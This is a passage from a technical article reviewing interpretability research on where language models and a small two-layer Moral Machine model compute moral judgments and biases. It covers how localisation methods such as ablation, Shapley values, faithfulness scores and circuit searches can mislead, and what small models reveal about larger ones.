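The shares measure how much each head contributes, but not whether a model needs these heads. To test this, Liga and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with their averages and measured how much of the gap disappeared. The table gives the median result across the 14 models.

| Prompt | Moral gap lost | Normative gap lost |
|---|---|---|
| Examples, then "is morally" | 23% | 28% |
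| Examples, then "is" | 18% | 21% |
| "is" and nothing else | 24% | 22% |
| A question whether the act is good or bad | 30% | 35% |
| "is socially" | 37% | 35% |

Ten random heads removed about 1 to 3 percent for the prompts where the paper gives a figure. In every row, the loss is about the same for normative pairs and moral pairs.

The researchers also tested 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, an existing benchmark of moral judgment. Half describe acceptable acts, such as training a large dog to shake hands, and half describe unacceptable ones, such as smothering a baby. Removing the ten heads eliminated 37 to 39 percent of the score difference between the two groups, depending on the prompt, while removing random sets of ten heads eliminated 1 to 3 percent. This shows that the heads matter for text the researchers did not write. It does not show whether the heads respond specifically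 to morality, because the test had no matching set of non-moral scenarios.

The ten heads seem to work through later components, since their direct contribution to the answer accounts for only about 2 percent of the difference between positive and negative words. At the final token, they put 28 percent of their attention on "is morally", compared with 15 percent for the average head, and this share was nearly the same for moral and normative pairs. The verdict also appeared later when the prompt included the cue word "morally". Half of the gap was present at the final token about halfway through the layers without the word, and about two thirds of the way through with it. The layer in which a study locates moral judgment may therefore depend on how its prompts are worded.

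### Features that follow a word

Many researchers look for moral content in features rather than in heads or neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden state from a few items in a large dictionary:

$$h \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Each feature $d_j$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and $z_j$ is its activation. "Sparse" means that nearly all activations are zero for any given text. One dictionary for Llama-3.2-1B has 16,384 features and uses 64 at a time. Each feature is meant to stand for one recognisable concept, whereas single neurons often respond to several unrelated ones.

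Liga and colleagues used 14 such dictionaries for seven of their models. Each dictionary contained between 37 and 222 features that separated the older moral pairs from neutral ones, but far fewer that separated moral from normative pairs. This suggested that most of the features encode normative judgment in general, but exchanging the last words of the prompts in Llama-3.2-1B cast doubt on that interpretation. The table gives the features' average activation.

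| Content | Ending in "morally" | Ending in "typically" or a similar phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Normative | 0.108 | not reported |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

The features respond mostly to the final word. They activate on a sentence about the weather that ends in "morally", but hardly at all on a sentence about theft that ends in "typically". The new pairs confirmed this in all 14 dictionaries. With the cue word, descriptive phrases produced 70 to 99 percent of the activation that moral phrases did. Without it, activation on moral phrases fell to 1 to 33 percent of its former level. Starting a sentence with "Morally speaking" had almost no effect on these features, so they depend on the word at the position where the researchers read them.

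The dictionaries also miss much of what matters here. Let $d$ be the true difference between the hidden states for the two versions of a pair, and $\hat d$ the difference between their reconstructions. The proportion captured is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\lVert d - \hat d\rVert^2}{\lVert d\rVert^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction gives 1, and predicting no difference gives 0. With the cue word, the average was below 0 in 13 of the 14 dictionaries. A dictionary can rebuild each prompt fairly well and still get the small difference between two prompts wrong. The lack of a moral feature in such a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

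### What remains specific to moral content

The models distinguish the five standards. When asked to complete "is a matter of" after a few examples, each model gave the highest probability to the annotators' standard in 81 to 92 percent of cases. A classifier identified the standard from the output of the ten located heads 83 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance, but it did equally well with ten random heads. Although the standard can be decoded from the located heads, they contribute nearly the same share to judgments under every standard.

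Some of this information does affect the verdict. In the eight models with up to three billion parameters, the researchers used a linear approximation of the later layers to find the direction in the hidden state that makes moral words more likely. Removing that direction, or replacing it with another standard's direction, lowered the moral gap by 2 to 11 percent in seven of the eight models. The gaps for other pairs fell less or not at all. The researchers derived the direction from words like "morality" and not from their test pairs, so the effect cannot come from choosing a direction to fit those pairs.

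They found a similar remainder in neurons. Replacing the 25 neurons per layer that best separated moral from normative pairs lowered the moral gap by 5 to 9 percent in four Llama models and left the other gaps almost unchanged. The effect appeared only without the cue word.

Moral pairs also tend to have different topics from the others, so the researchers wrote 23 "twins" that differ only in who bears the consequence. For example, a driver sets off without fastening a child's seatbelt in one version and their own in the other. Removing the neurons weakened both verdicts about equally, so the neurons seem to respond more to the situation, such as danger in a car, than to the moral standard. The models often judged the harm to others more harshly. The gap was larger for the moral twin in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and smaller in none. The components the study identified explain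 little of that difference.

### How far the result reaches

The study is a preprint, and much of it is exploratory. Before running any model on the new pairs, the researchers fixed the comparison of shares, its margins and how they would interpret it. They designed many of the other tests later, including those with the ETHICS scenarios, the person pairs and the twins. Language models, not the human annotators, checked the person pairs and the twins. The main phrases are short and in English. The instruction-tuned models saw them as plain text to complete, without the chat format they normally use.

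The effect was weaker when models had to choose between two options, as in Moral Machine dilemmas. When Liga and colleagues presented the two versions of a pair as options A and B, removing the ten heads eliminated a median of 24 percent of the moral gap. Removing them reduced the gap more than removing any of the random sets of ten heads in only six of the 14 models, and in two models the gap grew. The evidence for a shared set of evaluation heads is therefore strongest for verdicts in words like "good" and "wrong", which the two-layer moral model never produces because it only chooses between two outcomes.

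### A matched control for the two-layer model

Goel and colleagues compared legality with four other biases but with no non-moral attribute, so their comparisons do not show whether the role of head 1 of layer 0 has anything to do with crime. Measuring importance as a share of the total would not weaken their result, because that head has about 85 percent of the total importance score for legality.

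Their data contain no good candidate for a morally irrelevant control, so a researcher would have to create an artificial one. The Intervention and CrossingSignal tokens do not name a kind of person, but players may have moral views about swerving and jaywalking. The side a group is on is morally irrelevant, but every character token has a side, so a researcher cannot add or remove it the way they can add or remove a criminal.

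Unlike a language model, the two-layer model also has no information about morality beyond the players' choices in its training data. It receives "Criminal" as one row in a table of 23 types, and every row starts with random numbers. Swapping the names "Criminal" and "Man" throughout the data would swap the two rows but otherwise leave training the same. A non-moral attribute with the same frequency and the same relation to players' choices would therefore end up in the same heads as "Criminal", on average over many training runs, so "moral" can only describe where this model's training answers came from.

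A useful control should show which statistical property of an attribute determines its location. A researcher could turn randomly chosen men in the data into a 24th type, men with red hats, and make them as common as criminals. Whenever a red hat appears on only one side and the player spared that side, the researcher would reverse the recorded answer with probability 0.2. If players spare such groups half the time, this lowers the rate from 50 to 40 percent. That 10-point drop matches the treatment effect for criminals, −0.10, so the two attributes would predict choices about equally well.

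Species needs a different control, because the preference for humans depends largely on which groups face each other. The researcher could also add blue hats, and reverse answers only when a group with red hats faces a group with blue ones. If the division of labour that Goel and colleagues propose is right, the preference against red hats alone should concentrate in layer 0 and the preference between red and blue in layer 1. If both ended up in layer 0, the need for comparison would not explain why the species preference is located in layer 1.

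The researcher should replace a criminal with an ordinary man in one set of dilemmas and a red-hatted man with an ordinary man in an otherwise identical set, then patch each of the four heads and compare its share of the effect in the two sets. An even split would give each head 25 percent, and the highest of the four shares will exceed that by chance, so the researcher should choose the head on some dilemmas and measure its share on others.

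## Testing whether the located component is the right one

A component can carry the bias even if removing it leaves the model's preference unchanged. In the invented model below, two attention heads, A and B, each copy "criminal on side 1" to the [CLS] token. One copy is enough for later components to produce a preference against criminals of 2.0 in the model's score.

| Heads left intact | Preference against criminals |
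|---|---|
| A and B | 2.0 |
| A only | 2.0 |
| B only | 2.0 |
| Neither | 0 |

Removing either head A or head B alone doesn't change the bias about criminals, but removing both eliminates it. A researcher who removed only one head at a time would wrongly conclude that neither contributes to the bias.

### Necessity

To test whether a component is necessary, researchers remove it and measure how much of the preference disappears. If the preference shrinks, the rest of the network can't fully make up for the loss. If it stays the same, the component may be irrelevant, or another part of the network may be doing its job.

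Real language models do have components that can substitute for others. *Interpretability in the Wild* found backup heads that take over when the main heads are removed, as Yavuz notes in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026). McGrath and others (2023) described the Hydra effect, in which later layers compensate for removed ones. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) cite this work as evidence that patching whole components can miss some that matter, because normally inactive components become active after the intervention.

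A backup head becomes active only when another head is removed, unlike heads A and B, which are both active all the time. To detect a backup, the researcher can repeat the removal while holding all other heads at their original outputs. For example, a head might contribute −2.0 to the score, and a backup might supply −1.6 once that head is gone. An ordinary removal then shows a loss of only 20 percent, but the loss is 100 percent when the backup is frozen at its original output of zero. Freezing would not reveal the redundancy of A and B, because the original output of either one is enough on its own.

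In the two-layer moral model, only later components can compensate for a removed one. The two heads in a layer work in parallel from the same hidden state, so removing one does not change the other's output. The two heads can still do the same work before either is removed.

### Shapley values and the 64 subsets

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a joint result among the members of a group. For component $i$ in a set $N$ of $n$ components, the value is

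$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $v(S)$ is the preference that remains when only the components in $S$ are intact. This is the same as restoring the components one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what component $i$ adds. Head A adds 2.0 if it comes before B and nothing if it comes after, so its value is 1.0. So is B's, and each head gets half of the credit.

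However, Shapley values don't show how the heads work together. If the model needed both heads, each would again get 1.0, because each would add 2.0 when restored last and nothing when restored first.

| | Loss if A is removed | Loss if B is removed | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 0 | 0 | 1.0 and 1.0 |
| Both heads are needed | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 and 1.0 |

The moral model is small enough that a researcher could measure its preference with every subset of its components removed, which would show the effects of the components alone and in combination. Its four heads and two MLP blocks have $2^6 = 64$ subsets. The researcher could "remove" a component by replacing its output with its output on a paired dilemma that has men in place of the criminals. Testing the two groups in both orders takes 128 runs per pair of dilemmas, or 2.56 million runs for 20,000 pairs. Each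 run needs roughly ten million arithmetic operations, so a single graphics card could finish in minutes.

The six Shapley values would also sum exactly to the bias, because replacing all six outputs gives the score for the men and replacing none leaves the score for the criminals. Goel and colleagues do not report results for combinations of components.

Testing every subset of the model's 512 MLP neurons is impossible. Yavuz avoided this problem in three language models of one to two billion parameters by selecting 12 neurons and testing all 4,096 subsets of them. The models answered questions that take two steps, such as finding the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from a question about the first step alone, whose answer is "France". This reversed the model's preference between the final and intermediate answers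 in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of random neurons never did.

In 17 of those 28 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each reverse the preference. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only narrowly favoured the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was confident. The contrast is tentative because Yavuz chose the dividing line between narrow and confident cases after seeing some of the results. It is plausible, though, since a small change can reverse a narrow preference. In a close Moral Machine dilemma, many different subsets could appear to decide the outcome. Measuring changes in the score instead of reversed decisions reduces this problem.

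### Sufficiency

To test whether a circuit is sufficient, the researcher keeps it and replaces everything else. The result is usually a faithfulness score:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{s_{\text{circuit}}(\text{right}) - s_{\text{circuit}}(\text{wrong})}{s_{\text{model}}(\text{right}) - s_{\text{model}}(\text{wrong})} \times 100\%$$

A score of 100 percent means that the circuit alone favours the right answer as strongly as the full model does.

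A circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on how the researcher replaces the outputs of the model's other components. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined the circuit from *Interpretability in the Wild*, which had scored 87 percent. Replacing individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score. Using outputs from another prompt instead of averages lowered it, and so did replacing outputs at every token instead of only at those outside the circuit. Some combinations of choices gave scores above 100 percent, and others below zero. Miller and colleagues list six such choices and compare seven earlier studies, each of which made a different set of choices.

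The original circuit consists of connections at specific tokens, so replacing connections at those tokens tests it most directly. But this method gave a median score well over 100 percent, which means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than GPT-2 does. The circuit probably leaves out components that weaken this preference.

Averages can also hide failures. A circuit that scores 20 percent on one prompt and 180 percent on another averages 100 percent without reproducing the model on either. Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of percent for some prompts. Extreme values also occur in averages over whole datasets. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports one circuit with a faithfulness of 348 percent and another with 7 percent.

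Even a perfect score does not single out one circuit. In the invented model, head A alone scores 100 percent, and so does head B alone. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted the perfect circuits in a network small enough to search completely. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The search found 85 circuits that reproduced the function perfectly, and each had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates.

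Widening the networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, though not to one. These networks were not transformers, and the moral model's six large components allow far fewer combinations. But the problem of multiple interpretations would apply in full to a claim about particular neurons in the moral model.

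*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves in general that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with a model's size that some different sets of connections add up to almost the same output, and to the same answer if the decision isn't close. The proof doesn't show that a typical search will find these circuits.

### Patches that open an unused path

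Sufficiency tests can be even more misleading when a researcher patches a single direction in a component's activations instead of the whole component. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output. Unit $h_1$ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while $h_2$ can affect the output but is zero for every input. Patching the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$.

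The patch works perfectly, although it leaves $h_3$ unchanged. It uses the difference in $h_1$, which the network ignores, to activate $h_2$, which the network otherwise never uses. A researcher searching for the direction with the largest effect could choose this direction and conclude that it carries the input.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They trained one direction in the activations of the layer-8 MLP block, and another in the hidden state after that layer, to change the model's answer. The percentages below show how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100 percent, the model on average favours neither name.

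| What the researchers patched | MLP block | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 124% |
| The trained direction | 47% | 141% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

Patching the whole MLP block slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching one direction within the block greatly weakened it, which is suspicious. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that cannot influence later computation. The direction in the hidden state passed the same check.

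An MLP block has room for many such directions. GPT-2 small's blocks convert 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of activation space have no effect on the output. The proportion is the same in the moral model, whose blocks convert 256 activations into 64 numbers. Any search for a "criminal direction" there should include this check.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. It attributes the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The three-unit network gives the objection some support, because Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that describing its hidden layer with rotated axes makes the misleading direction the one that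 carries the signal. They reply that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of different components.

As in the debate over attention weights, the two sides partly want different things from an explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that Wu's side defends these directions as useful for predicting and controlling a model, whether or not the model normally uses them. That is a good defence if the goal is to change a decision, but locating the source of a bias requires finding a direction the model does normally use.

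### Completeness

A circuit is complete if nothing outside it can produce the preference. To test this, the researcher removes the whole circuit and checks whether the preference disappears. In the invented model, head A alone is sufficient but not complete, because head B can still produce the preference. A and B together are both sufficient and complete. The 45 neurons that Goel and colleagues found are far from complete, since removing them leaves the model with more than nine tenths of its above-baseline agreement with the labels.

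A circuit with more components passes the completeness test more easily, so passing is weak evidence that the circuit is the right one unless it is small. All four heads of the moral model together are complete for every bias it has, because only attention brings information to the [CLS] token. A useful result would be the smallest set of components whose removal abolishes the preference against criminals, with a check that the other preferences remain.

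### Comparison with random components

Removing the same number of randomly chosen components, of the same type and from the same layers, shows whether the located ones matter more than most. This comparison works well for neurons, because there are many possible sets to draw from, but badly for the moral model's four heads, because a head chosen at random has a one in four chance of being the most influential.

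Components can also pass this test without carrying information about the question. In another experiment, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, two-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while doing the same to 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. The selected neurons also had similar effects on reworded questions and on new ones.

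When Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals, the preference hardly changed. The activations were almost the same for every question. They typically differed by 0.12 from their average on the other questions, compared with a typical size of 2.53. The model needed this nearly constant signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that it carried information about a particular country.

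A similar doubt applies to the 45 neurons in the moral model, because Goel and colleagues also set them to zero and used random neurons as the control. These neurons' activations vary with the input, unlike those in Yavuz's experiment, but the effect of zeroing them may still come partly from removing their average activation.

### Stability across data and settings

A located component should also stay the same when a researcher repeats the analysis with other examples. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated circuit searches on three language tasks in GPT-2 small and two Llama models with one billion parameters. For each task, they drew 100 new datasets at random from the original examples, allowing repeats. They compared the resulting circuits by their Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided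 by the number in either:

$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

The average index was 0.561, at which two circuits of equal size would share about 72 percent of their connections. Results were more stable with new datasets from the same source (0.79) and with reworded prompts (0.80). Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum average of 0.8 on resampled data for calling a circuit stable.

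Changing the settings had a stronger effect. In one Llama model, two versions of the same search method found circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only three (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the inputs, so accuracy was no basis for choosing between them.

Some of this instability comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, the effect of a connection, measured by exact patching, varied across inputs by about half its average size. Gradient-based estimates of the same effects varied by more than their average size. Using exact patching on the moral model would avoid the extra noise from gradient-based estimates, but researchers would still have to average over different dilemmas.

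In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) examined claims, like that of Goel and colleagues, that a behaviour belongs to early or late layers. He tested 15,840 combinations of published settings on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. Of these circuits, 47.9 percent had most of their components in early layers, 43.6 percent in late layers and 8.5 percent in middle layers.

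Much of the disagreement depends on the size of the circuit the researcher keeps. Mahale found that 84 percent of the largest circuits pointed to early layers, while 74 percent of the smallest pointed to late ones. Among circuits of the same size, 27 percent of pairs still disagreed about the layers, compared with 38 percent for random circuits. The searches therefore find something real, but two competent researchers could easily publish opposite locations. Mahale studied only one model and one task.

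It is less clear whether different circuits also behave differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, searches on varied inputs find circuits with different connections that do the same job. Mahale, however, found that his circuits were not interchangeable. Two circuits typically got the same share of prompts right, but they agreed on which ones hardly more often than chance would predict.

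Broader claims seem to be more stable. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of heads and MLP blocks stayed consistent across inputs but were not specific to one task, partly because circuits for different tasks shared most of their MLP blocks. Circuits made of neurons were task-specific but varied across inputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a very different circuit. By contrast, *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) cites earlier work in which the coarser structure of circuits stayed consistent during training and across model sizes. A claim about a layer or a head is therefore more likely to hold up when the analysis is repeated than a claim about 45 particular neurons, but it is less likely to concern only one bias.

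Retraining the moral model ten times would provide a further check. If legality were equally likely to end up in either layer, it would end up in layer 0 in at least nine of the ten new models only about 1 percent of the time. Such a result would show that the pattern was not an accident of one training run. It would not validate the measurement, because a flawed importance score can be wrong in the same way in every run. Exact patching of the new models would still be needed to confirm the location.

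### Models with known answers

When researchers know how a network works, they can check whether a method finds the right parts. Tracr, a compiler for transformers, produces such networks by converting a short program into weights, without training. One program computes, at each position in a text, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. The network has two layers with one head each, and the program uses only the MLP block in the first layer and the head in the second.

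Three automatic search methods at first seemed to make mistakes on this network and on another that reverses a sequence. Miller and colleagues traced the apparent mistakes to the answer key. In the network that counts x's, the key included a connection that carries only information about each token's position from the input to the second head. The network needs this information, which is lost when the connection is set to zero. But the search methods replaced the connection's value with its value from another input, which changes nothing because positions are the same in every input. Once Miller and colleagues corrected the key to match this kind of replacement, all three methods found exactly the right connections in both networks.

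Localisation methods can work perfectly on tiny compiled programs, but the correct circuit still depends on what counts as removing a component. Localisation is harder in trained networks because training can leave redundant parts that a compiler would not normally create. The same problem arises when methods are ranked by how well they agree with a previously published circuit. Mahale cites MIB, a 2025 benchmark for interpretability methods, in support of standardised evaluation.

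A researcher could also test the importance score against a known answer by planting a new preference in a chosen head of the moral model. One way is to add a new character type to the data, then train only that type's embedding and the chosen head, with the rest of the trained network frozen, until the model disfavours the new type. The importance score should then identify that head. Repeating this for each of the four heads would show how often the score picks the right one, compared with one time in four for guessing. Later components would still help turn the head's output into a decision, so the known answer covers only the head that learned to carry the information.

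### Location as a guide to editing

Goel and colleagues suggest reducing the bias against criminals by clamping head 1 of layer 0 or by removing the relevant direction from the model's representations. They present both edits as more targeted than rebalancing the training data, but they did not test either one.

Results on factual knowledge give reason for caution. According to Makelov and colleagues, Hase and others showed in 2023 that editing weights can change a fact even when the fact does not seem to be stored in those weights. These were rank-one edits, which change a weight matrix so that its output shifts along only one direction.

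Makelov and colleagues explain this finding with the same unused paths that make some patches misleading. Let $h$ be the row of a block's neuron activations, $W$ its output matrix and $v$ a direction of length 1. Setting the activations along $v$ to a fixed value $p$ gives the output

$$\big(h + (p - h v)\,v^\top\big) W = h\,\big(W - v v^\top W\big) + p\,v^\top W$$

The right-hand side is the output of a block with a rank-one change to its weights, plus a constant. So if a patch can change an answer by activating an unused path, a weight edit can too. A successful edit shows that the edited weights can influence the answer, but not that they produced it before the edit.

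Makelov and colleagues also cite studies in which such edits changed one fact but often failed to change others that logically depend on it. Similarly, an edit to the moral model might remove the preference for men over criminals but still leave criminals at a disadvantage when the choice is between a criminal and a dog.

Evidence on social bias is more favourable to localisation, but it is mixed. Cai and colleagues found that editing the layers they had located worked better than editing other layers. Chintam and colleagues, however, found that fine-tuning the attention heads they had located worked little better than fine-tuning random ones.

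A researcher could test whether location helps in the moral model by clamping each of the four heads in turn and measuring the treatment effect for criminals, the other preferences and overall accuracy. The importance score would be a good guide if clamping head 1 of layer 0 reduced the effect most and did the least other damage. If clamping another head worked just as well, the edit might still be useful, but the score would not have helped to find it.

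The comparison should also include a method that needs no localisation. Counting every criminal as a man before the dilemma enters the network would make the model treat criminals and men identically, without affecting dilemmas that contain no criminals. Clamping a head can hardly do better than this. Locating the bias could be more useful in a language model, where information about a person's criminal record may be spread over many words, leaving no single input to relabel.

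## What a very small model can show about larger ones

Goel and colleagues hope to extend their work to language models. If their result carried over, a researcher examining a 32-layer language model could start by looking for the preference against criminals in the early layers and the preference for humans over animals in later ones. Similar choices are not evidence that the result carries over, because two networks can make the same choices but compute them differently. Goel and colleagues cite a test of 52 language models on Moral Machine dilemmas, in which larger models' answers were closer to average human preferences. That result does not show which layers produce the answers.

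### Depth, input, training and multiple solutions

In a two-layer model, a preference can form only in layer 0 or layer 1, so two biases would often fall in different layers by chance. Layer 1 of the moral model is at once the second layer, the last layer, the upper half of the network, and the first layer in which the [CLS] token's attention can reflect both groups. In a 32-layer model, the second layer is layer 1, the upper half starts at layer 16, and the last layer is layer 31. Finding the species preference in layer 1 of the small model could therefore suggest any of these positions in the larger one.

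The moral model also receives one token for each type of character, which already contains the count and the side. Goel and colleagues chose a shallow network partly because their scenarios do not require the deep hierarchical composition that language does. A language model that reads "a man who robbed a bank last year" has to combine several words before its hidden states can represent a criminal. "Cat" is a common word, so its embedding can indicate the species from the start. In text, the preference against criminals could therefore form after the preference for humans, which would reverse the published order for reasons unrelated to morality.

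Training differs just as much. Every parameter of the moral model is trained for one task, and its only moral information comes from one crowd's clicks. A language model learns from text on all subjects, so its heads serve other tasks too. The ten heads that Liga and colleagues located, for instance, contributed as much to verdicts on bad manners as to verdicts on cruelty. A head devoted to criminals might exist in the small model only because that model has no other task. After this training, most language models go through instruction tuning, which can change a bias considerably, as it did with the Knobe effect.

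Two networks with the same depth, input and training data might still solve the task in different ways. Goel and colleagues report locations for one trained network, which could have learned just one of several possible solutions. The best evidence on this problem comes from arithmetic tasks, where researchers can sometimes work out a network's whole algorithm.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

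In modular addition, a network learns the remainder of $a+b$ after division by a fixed number. Adding hours works this way, since three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to do this with 59 numbers and found at least two algorithms. Both place the numbers around a circle. The "Clock" algorithm adds the angles of the two inputs. The "Pizza" algorithm averages their positions, which gives a point inside the circle, and finds the slice that contains it. The two algorithms give a candidate answer $c$ these scores:

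$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here $w$ sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. Both scores are highest for the right answer, but the Pizza score shrinks when the inputs are nearly opposite each other. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums differ. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. In one Pizza network, accuracy was 32.8 percent with a single circle, 91.4 percent with three circles, and 100 percent with the whole network.

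To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues mixed each head's learned attention with constant attention in varying proportions. Networks with mostly learned attention tended to use the Clock, and those with mostly constant attention tended to use the Pizza. The switch was fairly sudden, and wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to use the Clock. All the one-layer networks in this comparison reached 100 percent validation accuracy, so a researcher looking only at their answers could not have told the algorithms apart.

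Circles were also less common in deeper transformers, appearing in 34 percent of those with one layer but in 10, 12 and 6 percent of those with two, three and four layers. The remaining networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study. Some of the difference may come from width, because the one-layer figure seems to include networks of many widths, while the deeper networks all had a width of 128. Still, an algorithm identified in one-layer networks was a poor guide to how two-layer networks worked.

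The same doubt applies to the moral model's alternative configurations. They have almost the same accuracy, but only one has a published map of its biases. Adding a third layer could have moved the legality bias to another part of the network without visibly changing the model's accuracy.

### What stays the same between random starts

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied a broader family of tasks, such as combining two of the 120 possible reorderings of five objects. They proposed that a network turns each reordering into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and reads off the result. The suitable sets of matrices are known from mathematics, and for five objects there are six non-trivial ones. The network they examined most closely used two of the six, which together explained 84.8 percent of the variance in its output scores.

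Networks with other random starting weights differed in which of the available sets they learned, how many they learned, and in what order. Chughtai and colleagues therefore separate two hypotheses. Strong universality holds that models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits, while weak universality holds only that they share underlying principles, which they implement somewhat arbitrarily. The results supported only the weak form, and the researchers conclude that interpreting a single network is not enough to understand others.

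For the moral model, weak universality might mean that every retrained copy combines information about individuals and then compares the two groups, but that the heads responsible vary from copy to copy. The layers could vary too.

Even the shared principle is in dispute. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, report that Stander and others examined networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions and found a different mechanism. McCracken and colleagues argue that the known solutions to modular addition, including the Clock and the Pizza, are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles a method for finding a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave 3 when divided by 7, and several leave 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. In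 the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of similar candidates, and the output layer combines these sets. They found this pattern in transformers and plain networks with one to four layers.

This is good evidence that an algorithm can stay the same when the circuit changes, but the more abstract description also predicts less, because it does not specify which neurons, heads or layers carry out the algorithm. For the moral model, a similarly abstract description would be "it adds up character weights and compares the two sides". That would probably hold for many retrained copies, but it also fits a regression with 22 weights and no layers.

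McCracken and colleagues also provide direct evidence that the form of the input affects what a network learns. A plain network with one hidden layer and a separate input unit for every number learns about half as many frequencies (ways of spacing the numbers around a circle) as there are numbers, which is 29 frequencies for 59 numbers. With a learned embedding or more layers, the network used far fewer. If such a change alters the solution to simple addition, replacing 46 character tokens with a paragraph of text could plausibly alter the solution to a moral dilemma.

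### Where moral features peak in Llama and Qwen

Pretrained language models also differ from one another. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for five areas of morality (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used a language model to expand a published set of short scenarios to about 200 for each area, plus a similar number of breaches of social convention. Human experts reviewed the new scenarios. At each layer, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state for social conventions from the average for each area to get a direction for that area.

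The researchers had sparse-autoencoder dictionaries for four of the models, and they measured how closely the ten best-matching features at each layer aligned with the moral direction. The next table lists the layer with the closest match and its relative depth, which is the share of layers completed at that point.

| Model | Layers | Peak | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 32 | Layer 19 | 63% |
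| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 32 | Layer 15 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 28 | Layer 23 | 86% |
| Qwen3-30B, base | 48 | Layer 39 | 83% |

Qwen2.5-7B also had a high value at layer 3 and then a dip in the middle layers, so its profile is roughly U-shaped. In Qwen3-30B, the match stayed weak until shortly before the peak. The Llama models peaked around the middle or somewhat after it. A researcher who studied only Llama would have looked for moral features in the wrong part of both Qwen models.

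Layers 23 and 39 both come about five sixths of the way through their respective Qwen models, so the two models look more alike by relative depth than by layer number. The model families still differ when compared this way. The researchers had dictionaries for only every fourth layer, so the two Llama peaks are one sampling step apart and may not differ at all. The dictionaries also varied in size and training data. The two instruction-tuned models give the cleanest comparison because their dictionaries have the same design and about 131,000 features each, and their peaks are still far apart.

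Yu and colleagues also projected Reddit posts onto the moral directions and measured how well this separated posts about each area from the comparison texts. After they corrected for the growth of hidden states with depth, separation in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B rose towards the last layers for four of the five areas, whereas the dictionary features for the same model point to the middle layers. Some of the apparent difference between model families may therefore come from the choice of measure.

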